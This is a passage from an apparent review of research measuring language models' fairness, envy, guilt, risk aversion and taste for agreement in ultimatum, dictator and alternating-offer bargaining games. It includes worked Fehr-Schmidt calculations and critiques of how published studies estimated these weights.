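| Offer | Utility of accepting | κ = 0 | κ = 10 | κ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.10 | 50% | 27% | 1% |
| 20% | 0.05 | 50% | 62% | 92% |
| 30% | 0.20 | 50% | 88% | over 99% |

A researcher estimates the weights by finding the values that make the observed answers most probable. The likelihood of a set of answers is the product of their probabilities, using P for each acceptance and 1 − P for each rejection. Suppose a model rejects an offer of 10% but accepts offers of 20% and 30%, and κ is 10. With α = 0.25 the likelihood is 0.73 × 0.62 × 0.88, or about 0.40. With α = 0 it is 0.23, and with α = 1 it is 0.005. These three answers make strong envy implausible but barely distinguish mild envy from none. In practice the researcher doesn't know κ either, and searches for the pair of α and κ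 with the highest likelihood.

This method works best when answers are somewhat inconsistent. If the model in the example gives the same three answers every time, any α between 0.125 and 0.333 puts the threshold between 10% and 20%, and raising κ then brings the likelihood as close to 1 as the researcher likes. Narrowing the range of α requires testing offers between 10% and 20%, since repeating the same three questions adds no information about where in that range α lies. This problem is common because most language models vary so little in their replies to a given prompt.

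If a responder ignores the offer and κ is close to 0, changing α barely affects the probabilities, so the answers contain almost no information about envy. A responder that accepts 80% of offers at every level doesn't fit the rule at all, because under the rule, choices unrelated to utility should be accepted 50% of the time. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a separate lapse parameter alongside precision and the preference weights.

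For proposers, the logit rule makes the probability of each possible offer proportional to e^(κU), where U is the offer's expected utility, including the chance that the responder refuses. Estimating β from offers therefore requires an assumption about how likely proposers think each offer is to be accepted. Blanco and colleagues assume that players' beliefs match how the other players actually choose. Pooling choices from four different games, they estimate α at 0.91 and β at 0.38, and these weights fit the choices significantly better than pure selfishness. The estimated κ is low, though. In games with around £20 at stake, two options have to differ by about £13 in utility for the predicted chance of choosing the better one to reach 73%.

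Blanco and colleagues fit one set of weights to everyone, so some of that apparent noise is disagreement between people. Similarly, if a researcher pools a language model's answers to several prompts, a model that is perfectly consistent within each prompt but treats a person differently from an AI will look imprecise. The weights can also differ by role. Blanco and colleagues report that Goeree and Holt, who fitted a similar model to seven two-stage bargaining games in 2000, estimated a guilt weight of 0.66 for proposers and 0.12 for responders.

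Language models are more closely connected to the logit rule than people are, because at each step a model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next word and turns the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which concerns risky choices and not fairness, estimates a precision of 1.48 for Google's Gemma 4 31B, so one more unit of utility for an option raises its score by about one and a half units. But researchers partly control this precision, because most interfaces have a temperature setting that divides the scores before sampling. A lower temperature makes the same preferences look more precise. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the highest-scoring word, which removes the variation that the likelihood method relies on.

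### More guilt and less envy than people?

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) made an early attempt to fit Fehr-Schmidt weights to language models in *LLM economicus?*. They began with nine models, all now superseded, including GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and three sizes of Llama 2. Six passed a test of whether they could work out what both players would get from an offer. These six played both roles with pots of 2 to 10 dollars and offers in whole dollars, and the researchers sampled each setting 100 times at a temperature of 1. They report 56 game settings alongside their main results but 10 in their appendix. Their gambling game also had 56 settings, so 10 is probably the right number for the ultimatum game.

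One study calculated α for each model by putting the smallest offer the model accepted more than half the time into the formula derived above, rather than by using a likelihood. It reports that the models showed less envy and more guilt than people.

The envy result uses the right formula and is based on answers to actual offers. Llama 2 13B is a difficult case because it refused every offer. Ross and colleagues describe its envy weight, α, as extremely large and leave it off their chart, but no value of α would make a responder refuse an offer of half.

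The guilt result has a more serious problem. Ross and colleagues cite Blanco and colleagues for their method, but their appendix gives the formula as β = 1 − (offer/pot), with the model's average ultimatum offer in place of the dictator's switching point. This reverses the formula's meaning, because a low switching point means that the player would sacrifice a lot for equality, while a low offer means that the player sacrifices little. A proposer who offers nothing therefore gets β = 1, the strongest guilt, and one who gives everything away gets β = 0.

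The six models offered between 46 and 62% of the pot on average, which the formula converts to guilt weights between 0.38 and 0.54. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which made the highest offers, gets the lowest weight. All six weights are above 0.315, the average of the human distribution that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, but a proposer would have to give away more than 68% of the pot to fall below that. The people in Blanco and colleagues' experiment offered 40% on average, and the same formula would give them a guilt weight of 0.60, higher than any of the models. The apparent difference between models and people therefore comes from the change of formula, and the published guilt weights should not be used.

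The same difficulty appears in a later study. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, had Google's Gemma-7B, another old and small model, play both roles with pots of 2 to 10 dollars, again 100 times per setting. They estimate α at about 0.454 and β at about 0.542, and conclude that Gemma, unlike humans, penalizes an unfair advantage more than an unfair disadvantage. They also write that Gemma accepts any positive offer as responder.

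An α of 0.454 is inconsistent with accepting every positive offer. It implies that the responder rejects offers below 0.454/1.908, or 24% of the pot. Offered 1 dollar out of 10, a responder with this weight would get a utility of 1 − 0.454 × 8 = −2.6 from accepting, so it would refuse. It would also refuse 2 dollars. A responder that accepts every positive offer should have an α close to 0.

The likely cause is the use of whole dollars. Corazzini and colleagues give the threshold as "close to 1", which only makes sense as an amount in dollars. If the pot is P dollars and the smallest accepted offer is 1 dollar, the formula gives α = 1/(P − 2). This is 0.125 for a 10-dollar pot, 0.5 for a 4-dollar pot and 1 for a 3-dollar pot, and it is undefined for a 2-dollar pot. A model that always accepts the smallest positive offer would therefore seem to have an envy weight well above 0, only because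 the pots are small and that offer is 1 dollar.

Corazzini and colleagues don't state how they combined the pots, so the exact figure has to be reconstructed. A plain average of 1/(P − 2) over pots of 3 to 10 dollars gives 0.34. A threshold of 1.43 dollars with the average pot of 6 dollars gives 0.454, and they report similar thresholds, about 1.46 and 1.52, for versions of the game where players have a gender. If they used the second method, Gemma sometimes refused 1 dollar, and "any positive offer" is a loose description.

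Accepting 1 dollar gives only an upper limit on α. A responder who takes 1 dollar out of 10 has an α between 0 and 0.125, and the largest pot gives the tightest limit. Blanco and colleagues dealt with the same imprecision by placing the threshold halfway between the highest offer refused and the lowest accepted, which would give an α of 0.06 for 1 dollar out of 10.

The published β of 0.542 matches the reversed formula. Subtracting it from 1 gives an average offer of about 46%, and Corazzini and colleagues report averages of 46 to 48% in the versions with gendered players. An average of 46% may not reflect a deliberate choice to offer less than half, because no one can split 3, 5, 7 or 9 dollars equally in whole dollars. A proposer who always offers half, rounded down where necessary, would average 45.6% over pots of 2 to 10 dollars. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, a proposer who knows that the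 responder will accept 1 dollar makes exactly these offers for every β between 0.5 and 1.

Gemma's guilt weight, β, may still be larger than its envy weight, α. If Gemma accepts 1 dollar out of 10 as responder, α is at most 0.125. If it also offers about half as proposer while predicting that other responders would accept 1 dollar, β is at least 0.5. The bound on β holds only if Gemma makes that prediction, which Corazzini and colleagues did not measure.

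## Does a generous offer show fairness, fear of rejection or a wish to agree?

A proposer that offers half may dislike getting more than the responder, or may expect the responder to reject a lower offer. It may also value reaching a deal for its own sake, which the Fehr-Schmidt utility function leaves out. These motives often lead to the same offer, as does risk aversion.

### A weight for agreement

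The simplest way to represent a wish to agree is to add a constant, the agreement weight λ, to a player's utility whenever the two players make a deal:

U_i = x_i − α · max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β · max(x_i − x_j, 0) + λ

Utility without a deal is still 0. λ has the same unit as the payoffs, so a player with λ = 10 would sacrifice up to 10 points to reach a deal.

In this invented example, the proposer divides 100 points and can offer 20, 30, 40 or 50. It believes the responder will accept these offers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.75, 0.95 and 1 respectively. The table shows the expected utility of each offer for three proposers: one who wants only points, one who also feels guilt, and one who also wants a deal.

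| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Selfish | Guilt (β = 0.45) | Agreement (λ = 150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 40.0 | 26.5 | 115.0 |
| 30 | 75% | 52.5 | 39.0 | 165.0 |
| 40 | 95% | 57.0 | 48.5 | 199.5 |
| 50 | 100% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 200.0 |

The selfish proposer offers 40, about what people offer on average, so an offer of that size doesn't require any concern for fairness. The other two offer half, for different reasons. With guilt alone, half becomes the best offer once β exceeds 0.07/0.19, or about 0.37. With a wish to agree alone, λ has to exceed 0.07/0.05, or 1.4 times the pot. The wish has to be this strong because raising the offer from 40 to 50 adds only five percentage points to the chance of a deal. A proposer with both motives can offer half at smaller weights, such as β = 0.2 and λ = 70 points, neither of which would be enough by itself.

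These cut-offs depend heavily on how likely the proposer thinks each offer is to be accepted. If it gives an offer of 40 an 85% chance instead of 95%, either a β of just over 0.08 or a λ of just over 10 points is enough for an equal offer. If it gives 40 an 80% chance and 30 a 70% chance, it offers half even with no guilt and no wish to agree. A researcher who doesn't know the proposer's beliefs could therefore infer almost any guilt weight from the same offer.

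Risk aversion works in a similar way. The selfish proposer in the table cares only about its average payoff, so it prefers a 95% chance of 60 points to a certain 50. A cautious player might take the certain 50. If utility is the payoff raised to a power r, where r = 1 means indifference to risk, offering half becomes best when r falls below about 0.28. At r = 0.5, a common textbook example of risk aversion, the proposer still offers 40.

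A wish to agree or a dislike of risk can explain a hyper-fair offer, such as 60 or 70 out of 100, only if the proposer doubts that half will be accepted. If the proposer is sure that half is enough, offering more neither raises the chance of a deal nor reduces the risk.

For responders, λ enters the acceptance condition directly. Taking the pot as 1, a responder accepts a share s below half if s − α(1 − 2s) + λ is at least 0. The threshold becomes

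s* = (α − λ) / (1 + 2α)

or 0 if λ is larger than α. A threshold of 10% of the pot, which is what Llama 3.3 70B stated on average, fits a responder with α = 0.125 and λ = 0. It fits α = 0.5 with λ = 0.3 equally well, and α = 1 with λ = 0.7. A responder who resents unequal splits but badly wants a deal behaves exactly like one who barely minds them. If λ can't be negative, the envy weights calculated from thresholds earlier are minimums. GPT-5 mini's threshold of nearly zero could mean that it has no envy, or that its wish to agree outweighs its envy.

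### Choices that would separate the motives

To tell whether a generous offer reflects fairness, fear of rejection or a wish to agree, the researcher has to change the ultimatum game so that one motive is removed or would lead to different behavior. Repeating the same game more times would not separate the motives.

The dictator game removes the responder's power to refuse, so fear of rejection has no role, and λ drops out because every division goes through. In the Fehr-Schmidt function, a dictator gives half if β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. Comparing the same player's gift and ultimatum offer shows how much of the offer depends on the responder's veto, but not whether the veto matters because of the payoff at stake, a dislike of risk or a wish to agree.

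Researchers can measure a proposer's beliefs by asking it how likely each offer is to be accepted. Suppose a model gives an offer of 40 points out of 100 a 95% chance but still offers 50. If it acts on the probability it states, it can't be a risk-neutral player that wants only money. Since a model may state one probability and act on another, it is more reliable to fix the odds in the prompt, for example by telling the model that a computer will decide for the responder and accept an offer of 40 points 95% of the time. Researchers can then remove the second player and have the model choose between a 95% chance of 60 points and a certain 50. A model that takes the 50 is averse to risk, and fairness can't explain its choice.

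To isolate λ, the researcher can remove envy and guilt by giving both players the same payoff as each other, whether or not they agree. If a deal gives each player 40 points and no deal gives each of them 45, a player accepts only if λ is at least 5 points. The researcher can estimate λ by lowering the equal split until the player refuses, much as the switching point in Blanco, Engelmann and Normann's dictator game gave an estimate of β.

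An even clearer test is a deal in which each player loses 5 points, when both could walk away and lose nothing. A player who wants money, equality or the largest combined payoff has no reason to accept it. A player with a λ of 5 or more would accept, but so would one that accepts every deal without reading the numbers. Deals with larger losses would distinguish the two, because a player with a λ of 10 would refuse to lose 50 points.

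Bin Tareaf's experiment is close to this design, although the splits on offer were unequal. Responders could get 40 points by refusing, yet Qwen3-8B accepted 10 points. If the model has no envy or guilt, this implies a λ of at least 30 points. But it accepted every offer under both rules, so inattention explains its choices just as well.

Varying the size of the pot can help too. If λ is a fixed sum, such as 20 dollars, it equals twice a 10-dollar pot but only 2% of a 1,000-dollar pot. In the example above, that proposer would offer half of the small pot and 40% of the large one. The guilt weight and power-form risk aversion each predict the same share at both sizes. A falling share would therefore point towards a taste for deals, provided that the proposer's beliefs about rejection stay the same. But those beliefs may change with the stakes. In the field experiment by Andersen and colleagues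 (2011), on which Polachek and colleagues based their design, people became less likely to reject low offers as the stakes rose. A selfish proposer who knew this would also offer a smaller share of a large pot.

### When nobody can refuse

Polachek and colleagues compared dictator gifts and ultimatum offers in ten models. They used the instructions from Andersen and colleagues' ultimatum experiment in villages in Northeast India, where the pots ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, and added a pot of 200,000 rupees. They also told the model that it already had either 0 or 493 rupees. They queried each model 150 times for each combination of game, pot and wealth. The table shows simple averages over the five pots.

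| Model | Dictator gift (% of pot) | Ultimatum offer (% of pot) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 | 37 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 35 |
| GPT-4 | 49 | 22 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35 | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 | 2 |

Two of the model labels, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, are doubtful because the identifiers in the appendix belong to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

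Only the first five models offered more as proposers than they gave as dictators. Polachek and colleagues describe these as strategically sophisticated and conclude that the other five fail to distinguish between a game with a veto and one without. Their reasoning holds for any fixed set of weights. If a dictator prefers giving 40% to giving any other share, adding a veto can raise its best offer but not lower it, as long as it thinks higher offers are at least as likely to be accepted. So no combination of β, λ and risk aversion explains why GPT-4 gives half as a dictator but offers only 22% when the other player can refuse.

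The prompts may also explain the reversal. Andersen and colleagues wanted to see low offers, so they urged proposers in the instructions to make them. The ultimatum prompt argues twice, at length, that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount and that the proposer should therefore offer the minimum. The dictator prompt gives similar advice in two sentences. GPT-4 and Kimi may have followed the longer argument more closely, in which case the reversal reflects the force of the advice and is weak evidence of whether they understood the veto. The advice appears to affect people as well. Andersen and colleagues' proposers offered 19% on average, about half of what people usually offer.

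The results for the first five models are easier to interpret because the prompt's advice discourages generous offers. A proposer that believed the advice would expect any positive offer to be accepted, so it would have no reason to offer more than it gave in the dictator game. These models offered more anyway, so they apparently expected some risk of rejection or valued reaching a deal.

DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest case. It gave practically nothing in the dictator game, which rules out a guilt weight above 0.5. In the ultimatum game its most common offer was a single rupee, but it often offered more. The model writes out its reasoning before answering, and Polachek and colleagues reproduce two examples with a pot of 20 rupees. In both, it notes that people often reject offers below about 20% and settles on 5 rupees as a safer choice, so it seems to be protecting its own payoff. In one example,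 however, it also considers 1, 5, 8 and 10 rupees and repeatedly changes its view of what the user wants, because the prompt asks it to respond as a human but also argues for the minimum. It may be partly trying to maximise the chance of giving the expected answer.

Dictator gifts don't reveal a stable guilt weight in every model either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half of a 20-rupee or 200-rupee pot and exactly 20% of a 2,000-rupee pot, in all 300 replies at each size. It gave half of 200,000 rupees, also without variation. Sampling noise therefore can't explain the difference. A single β can't explain it either, because β would have to be above 0.5 for an equal gift and exactly 0.5 for a gift of 20%. At 2,000 rupees, Sonnet also offered more as a proposer than it gave as a dictator, the reverse of its usual order.

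The way ultimatum offers change with pot size is just as hard to reconcile with fixed weights. If λ were fixed, the share offered should fall steadily as the pot grows, but only Gemini 1.5 Pro's did. GPT-3.5 Turbo offered 9% of 20 rupees, 39% of both 200 and 2,000, and 10% of 200,000.

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) also finds generosity without any threat of rejection. It tested ten open-weight models from Mistral, Microsoft, Google, Meta and AllenAI, and most split the pot nearly equally as dictators. Cook and colleagues then estimated Fehr-Schmidt weights with a method that separates the models' preferences from randomness in their choices. They found a stronger aversion to inequality than experiments with people usually find. Because a dictator's split can't be refused, fear of rejection can't be the whole explanation of an equal split for most of these models.

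It is less certain that this reflects a concern for fairness. When Cook and colleagues disguised the task, for instance as a currency exchange, the models kept more for themselves. Switching from the first to the third person also changed the allocations. A player who cared about the final payoffs would choose the same allocation however the task was worded. Cook and colleagues point to training that rewards answers people like, which could lead a model to share when it recognises a situation in which sharing looks good. Some models' written reasoning also showed signs of familiarity with the economic literature, and the researchers did not try to separate the effect of that knowledge from preference. A high β therefore describes how these models answer questions about sharing, and it may not predict their behaviour in a negotiation that doesn't resemble such a question.

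One comparison suggests that the preferences models express when asked directly about outcomes carry over poorly to games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* fitted preferences to models' answers to such questions and used them to predict play in several games. In every game, every model took more for itself than its fitted preferences predicted.

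When the total payoff isn't fixed, dictator choices can also show whether a player wants to increase it. The economists Charness and Rabin had dictators choose between two pairs of payoffs with different totals, so a dictator could give up equality, or some of their own money, to increase the combined payoff. Later versions of *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) put these choices to four models 100 times each. Llama 3 70B tended to choose selfishly, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model leaned towards the larger total.

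In the ultimatum game, a player who cares about the combined payoff behaves just like one who wishes to agree, because every deal pays out the whole pot and every rejection destroys it. A player who values each point of the total as much as 0.3 points of its own behaves as if λ, the value it places on agreement itself, were 30% of the pot. Unlike a fixed taste for deals, this λ grows with the pot, so the player offers the same share whatever the pot's size. It also disappears in the test where both players lose by agreeing.

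### Is it caution?

Independent evidence suggests that models are risk averse. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return varies. Every model was risk averse, though the estimated strength of that aversion differed by a factor of almost four. According to the fitted equation, the least risk-averse model would switch from a portfolio with a 10% expected return and a 30% standard deviation to one with a 35% standard deviation if the expected return rose to about 11.1%. The most risk-averse model would need it to rise to about 15.2%.

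These estimates can't be used directly in the calculation for the ultimatum game. They are in percentage points of annual return, and the models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, whereas Araujo and Uhlig's proposers wrote a rationale first. Nine of the twelve models also strongly favoured one label over the other when offered two identical portfolios, a bias that matters most when options are close.

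A better comparison is the bomb risk game. A player opens as many boxes as they like and earns more with each one, but loses everything if one of them contains a bomb. An ultimatum proposer faces a similar trade-off, since each point it keeps raises both its possible payoff and its chance of ending up with nothing. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models are less risk-averse than people in this game. This doesn't conflict with the portfolio finding, since models can be averse to risk and still be less so than people. But the result makes it unlikely that unusual caution explains why some models offer more than people.

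In the same experiment, the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models gave more than people did in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot reject the offer, but only Qwen offered more than people in the ultimatum game. The GPT and DeepSeek models therefore differed more clearly from people when rejection was impossible, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fear of rejection explained their generosity.

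Polachek and colleagues' experiment also varied the proposer's wealth. Someone who already has 493 rupees has less reason to worry about losing another 20, so risk aversion predicts lower offers from wealthier proposers. Guilt predicts no change if proposers compare only what each side gets from the pot, and higher offers if they count their existing wealth as part of their advantage. Wealthier proposers offered less in nine of the ten models, by about 15 percentage points for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 and 9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. People in the original experiment showed no significant effect.

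If caution is the reason, though, the effect should almost vanish with a pot of 200,000 rupees, because 493 is trivial by comparison. Polachek and colleagues estimated one wealth effect per model across all pots, so we can't tell from their regression whether it does. The prompt's wording may also be responsible. The prompt already began with a reminder to respond as a human, and adding a second raised Kimi's offers by 30 percentage points and Opus's by 21, but lowered Sonnet's by 7.

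### Do models aim for acceptance?

Araujo and Uhlig tried to infer the models' objectives from how much money their offers gave up and from the models' stated reasons. They conclude that the models do not maximise the proposer's expected payoff and that a key goal is to ensure that the responder accepts.

The forgone share is the fraction of the attainable payoff that the proposer does not get. The attainable payoff is the pot minus the responder's threshold, and an offer below the threshold counts as a total loss. For a human responder, the threshold is the 25% mentioned earlier. For an AI responder, it is the average minimum that the same model stated for that pairing and pot.

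A high forgone share can mean that the proposer offered too much or too little. If the responder accepts only offers of 25% or more, a proposer who offers 90% forgoes 87% of the attainable payoff, and one who offers 24% forgoes all of it. The table lists some of the highest forgone shares with the corresponding offers, which come from the fitted equation used earlier.

| Model and situation | Offer (% of pot) | Forgone share (%) | Main cause |
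|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, for itself, to an AI | 94 | 96 | Gives too much |
| Llama 3.2 3B, for itself, to a person | 83 | 77 | Gives too much |
| DeepSeek 32B, advising a user, facing an AI | 10 | 100 | Offers too little |
| Gemma 3 27B, advising a user, facing a person | 3 | 100 | Offers too little |
| GPT-5 mini, advising a user, facing a person | 4 | 92 | Offers too little |
| GPT-5 mini, advising a user, facing an AI | 1 | 96 | Offers too little |

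The two Llama results fit a proposer who puts acceptance first. The other four contradict this, because such a proposer would not recommend offers that fail. DeepSeek, for example, recommends offers below its own stated minimum at every pot size. These low offers look more like those of a proposer who is trying to maximise the payoff and expects the responder to accept almost anything.

When GPT-5 mini advises a user who faces an AI, the measured loss depends heavily on treating the threshold as a sharp cutoff. The offers average about 1% of the pot, and the model's stated minimum for that pairing averages slightly less than 1%. The forgone share of 96% can arise only if nearly all individual offers fall short of that minimum, by less than one percentage point. The measure therefore records an almost total loss even though play is very close to the equilibrium.

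The change in assumed thresholds also affects the finding that models generally forgo more when the responder is a person. When GPT-5 mini plays for itself, it offers about 7% to an AI and 18% to a person, yet its forgone share rises from 8% to 60%. The assumed threshold also rises, from nearly zero to 25%. GPT-5 mini offers more to people because they refuse low offers, but often not enough to meet that threshold.

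A gradual acceptance curve would give smaller estimated losses than a sharp threshold. With the invented probabilities from the start, a selfish proposer can expect at most 57 points. An equal offer yields 50, which is 12% below that maximum, compared with 33% below the maximum under a sharp threshold of 25%. An offer of 20% yields 40 points on average, a loss of 30%, whereas under the threshold the proposer would earn nothing. The claim that models earn less than they could would probably still hold for proposers who give away 80 or 90% of the pot. For equal offers, it depends on what the researcher assumes about responders.

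The stated reasons better support the idea that models make generous offers to get them accepted. Araujo and Uhlig found that many rationales treat rejection as the main danger and recommend giving up more to avoid it. The models most often mentioned fairness as a way to get the offer accepted. In some rationales, a generous split was the safe choice because the responder's needs and minimum acceptable offer were unknown. Many models changed their offers when the pot or the opponent changed but still justified them as fair, which suggests that appeals to fairness do little to determine the amount offered.

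In one example, Mistral 7B advises a user with 10 dollars to offer 9 to an AI, to maximise the chance of getting something. This would make sense for a selfish proposer only if an equal offer had less than a 20% chance of acceptance, because a 20% chance of 5 dollars is worth as much on average as a certain 1 dollar. If an equal offer had a 95% chance, the advice would make sense only for a proposer who valued agreement itself at more than 75 dollars. Yet Mistral's own answer as a responder is that it would accept a little under half. The advice fits a simpler rule of offering more to make acceptance likelier, without considering how much money the proposer gives up.

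GPT-5 mini's rationales usually follow the backward induction argument and recommend a minimal offer, sometimes with a warning that real people may punish unfairness. The six models therefore do not all share the goal of getting an offer accepted. That goal explains the generous answers reasonably well, but the low ones appear to be based on the assumption that the responder will accept.

### Concessions when refusal costs little

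In the ultimatum game, a proposer whose offer is refused gets nothing, so it is hard to tell a wish to agree from ordinary prudence. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, used a trading game in which a proposer whose offer is refused keeps what it has and loses only a turn. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player has a private value between 10 cents and 1 dollar for each of the other colours. On each of nine turns, one player in rotation proposes a swap, and the other two accept or decline.

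The researchers had 216 people play in groups of three, then replayed the same games with groups of GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro agents. They also built agents that estimate the other players' values from their past decisions and propose the trade with the highest expected gain. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The calculating agents earned the most, and other players refused many of their proposals. GPT-4o earned about as much as people did, and Gemini earned less. People tended to propose swaps of roughly equal numbers of chips, while the language models often offered more chips than they asked for, up to five for one, and made proposals that brought them little or no gain. Other players rarely refused the models' proposals.

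Many of the models' proposals would have left the proposer worse off than no trade. Fear of rejection and risk aversion can't explain these proposals, because rejection would have been better for the proposer and carried no risk. Guilt is also unlikely, since players didn't know what the chips were worth to the others and so couldn't tell who was ahead. Either a wish to agree or bad arithmetic would explain such proposals. Mistakes are a serious possibility, because Qian and colleagues report that two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, failed to make even basic profitable trades. The researchers left unprofitable trades out of their detailed analysis because they couldn't tell reciprocity or signalling from error.

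The low refusal rate is also ambiguous, because each group consisted of copies of the same model. Trades may have gone through because proposers made attractive offers, because responders accepted too easily, or both. Qian and colleagues suggest that training on cooperative dialogue, a tendency towards cautious answers, or an aversion to unequal outcomes may have made the models concede, but say their experiment can't distinguish between such causes. Pairing each model with the calculating agents would at least separate the two roles. If a model's proposals still succeeded against a responder that accepts only profitable trades, the model would be making real concessions. If it accepted losing trades from a proposer that always seeks a gain, it would be too ready to agree.

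## What do language models do when offers alternate and delay is costly?

Unlike the ultimatum game, alternating-offer bargaining lets a researcher compare the offer a player refuses with what that player asks for next, and see whether the split changes when one player becomes more patient than the other. A player who simply prefers equal shares would not change the split for that reason.

### GPT-5.4 against people

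At the University of Osaka in March 2026, Fu and colleagues ran the three-stage game described earlier, with 100 points and discount factors of 0.6 for player 1 and 0.4 for player 2. They split 78 participants into three groups of 26. Participants in the first group played one another, and those in the other two played GPT-5.4. Each participant played ten games, with a random role each time, and the researchers paid them for one picked at random.

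Two groups played against the model, which had the same prompt in both. In one group, nobody received the model's points. In the other, each participant had a 50% chance of receiving the model's earnings from a game against someone else, so points given to the model could become another person's money.

In equilibrium, player 1 opens with an offer of 16. The model offered 40 in 253 of its 260 openings and 16 in one. Five others were hyper-fair offers of 64, which leave the model 36 points. That is player 1's own continuation value, so the model may have calculated its own alternative when it needed the responder's.

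People offered an average of 41.7 points to other people and about 38 to the model. All but two participants always offered more than 16. The model's typical offer was close to the human average, though unlike people's, its offers hardly varied.

Fu and colleagues also sent the opening prompt to the model 260 times outside the laboratory, adding a request to explain the offer. The share of offers at 40 fell to 75%, the share at 16 rose to 10%, and the rest ranged from 0 to 100. The explanations mostly concern discounting and the responder's reasons to accept early, and rarely mention fairness. Fu and colleagues quote one as representative. In it, the model calculates that the responder should accept 17 or more, then offers 40 to make acceptance attractive. Because 17 is very close to the equilibrium, a failure to calculate doesn't explain this offer.

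Caution might explain why the model offered 40 rather than 16. In the group where the model's points went to nobody, nearly all of its openings were offers of 40, and people refused 14% of its openings. They would presumably have refused 16 far more often. Since the model was told in the prompt that the other player is human, 40 may have been a good opening even for a proposer who wanted only points.

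People accepted 98% of the model's offers below half when its points could become another participant's money, compared with 86% when the points went to nobody. However, people proposing splits to the model did not offer it significantly more on average when its points could become someone's money.

### Refusals that cost points

As responder, the model accepted 84% of the 260 openings that people made. To find out whether its refusals were costly rejections, Fu and colleagues calculated what they call the fairness gap:

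fairness gap = offer refused − 0.4 × (100 − counteroffer)

The second term is player 2's payoff if player 1 accepts the counteroffer, discounted to stage 1. A positive gap means that rejecting the offer makes player 2 worse off.

The model refused 41 opening offers, and 40 of those refusals left it with less than accepting would have. Its counteroffers averaged 58 and 59 in the two groups, close to the equilibrium counteroffer of 60, so it departed from equilibrium in its openings and refusals. The result of the test was nearly guaranteed, because a player who will counter with 60 keeps 40 points, worth 16 in stage 1. Refusing any offer above 16 therefore loses points, and people almost never offered less than that.

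The human results also call for caution. Of the 15 refusals of offers from other people, 11 were costly, compared with all 18 refusals of the model's offers in the group where its points went to nobody. Fu and colleagues find this difference statistically significant but warn that the numbers are small. The game's rules also contribute to the difference, because player 2 can get at most 0.4 × 100 = 40 points in stage 2. Refusing an offer of 40 therefore can't gain player 2 any points, and the model almost always offered 40.

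People's costly rejections are still informative, because everyone had passed a quiz that included a question on this calculation. After rejecting an offer, people kept most of the pot, offering an average of 27 points to other people and 19 to the model, whereas the model offered its opponent the larger share.

To map the model's responses more fully, Fu and colleagues gave it every possible opening offer from 0 to 100, 100 times each. The table shows some of the acceptance rates. The last column gives a proposer's estimated average earnings, assuming that the model counters every refused offer with 60 points, worth 36 to player 1 after discounting.

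| Opening offer | Model accepts | Proposer's expected points |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30% | 48 |
| 30 | 62% | 57 |
| 34 | 84% | 61 |
| 38 | 98% | 61 |
| 40 | almost always | 60 |

The model would nearly always reject an opening offer of 16, and the proposer would earn about 36. A selfish proposer does best by offering the model an amount in the mid to high 30s, so people's average offer of 38 was close to the best one. The model's own opening offer of 40 would also do almost as well as possible against a copy of itself. If the model predicts that others will respond as it does, its opening offers are consistent with maximizing only its own points, and its refusals are harder to explain.

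Envy can explain them. Suppose the model expects its counteroffer of 60 to succeed. In stage-1 points, it would then get 16 and player 1 would get 36, a difference of 20. Applying the Fehr-Schmidt function to these discounted payoffs, it accepts an offer of s points if

s − α(100 − 2s) ≥ 16 − 20α

which gives a threshold of

s* = (16 + 80α) / (1 + 2α)

The threshold is 16 points for a player without envy and approaches 40 as the envy parameter α grows. The model's acceptance rate passes 50% between 24 and 30 points, which corresponds to an α between 0.25 and 0.7. The ultimatum formula would give higher values, 0.46 to 0.75, because it ignores what the responder can get by continuing. If the model values a deal equally in either stage, a preference for agreement does not affect this comparison, because the model expects a deal whether it accepts or refuses.

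A player who forgets to discount would also refuse offers between 16 and 40, because it would compare them with the 40 points it plans to keep. But the model's acceptance rate rises steadily over that range. If some of its answers used the correct threshold of 16 and the rest used 40, the rate would be flat there, so these two calculations alone can't explain the rise. The model may also be applying a rough standard for a decent offer, perhaps one learned from reports of how people play.

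The counteroffer of 60 also doesn't prove that the model reasons backwards correctly. A player who splits the pot in proportion to the discount factors, 0.6 to 0.4, would give 60 points to player 1 and 40 to player 2 in every stage. The model's usual opening offer and counteroffer both produce this split. Fu and colleagues used only one pair of discount factors, so their results can't distinguish this proportional rule from backward induction in stage 2.

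### Many versions of the game

*GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of two-player economic games whose bargaining games follow Rubinstein's model. Each player has a discount factor of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 or 1, and the pot is 100, 10,000 or 1,000,000. The game either has a known limit of 12 rounds or ends at a late point that the players don't know. Players may or may not know each other's discount factor, and may or may not be able to attach free-text messages to their offers. These settings combine to make 384 versions of the game.

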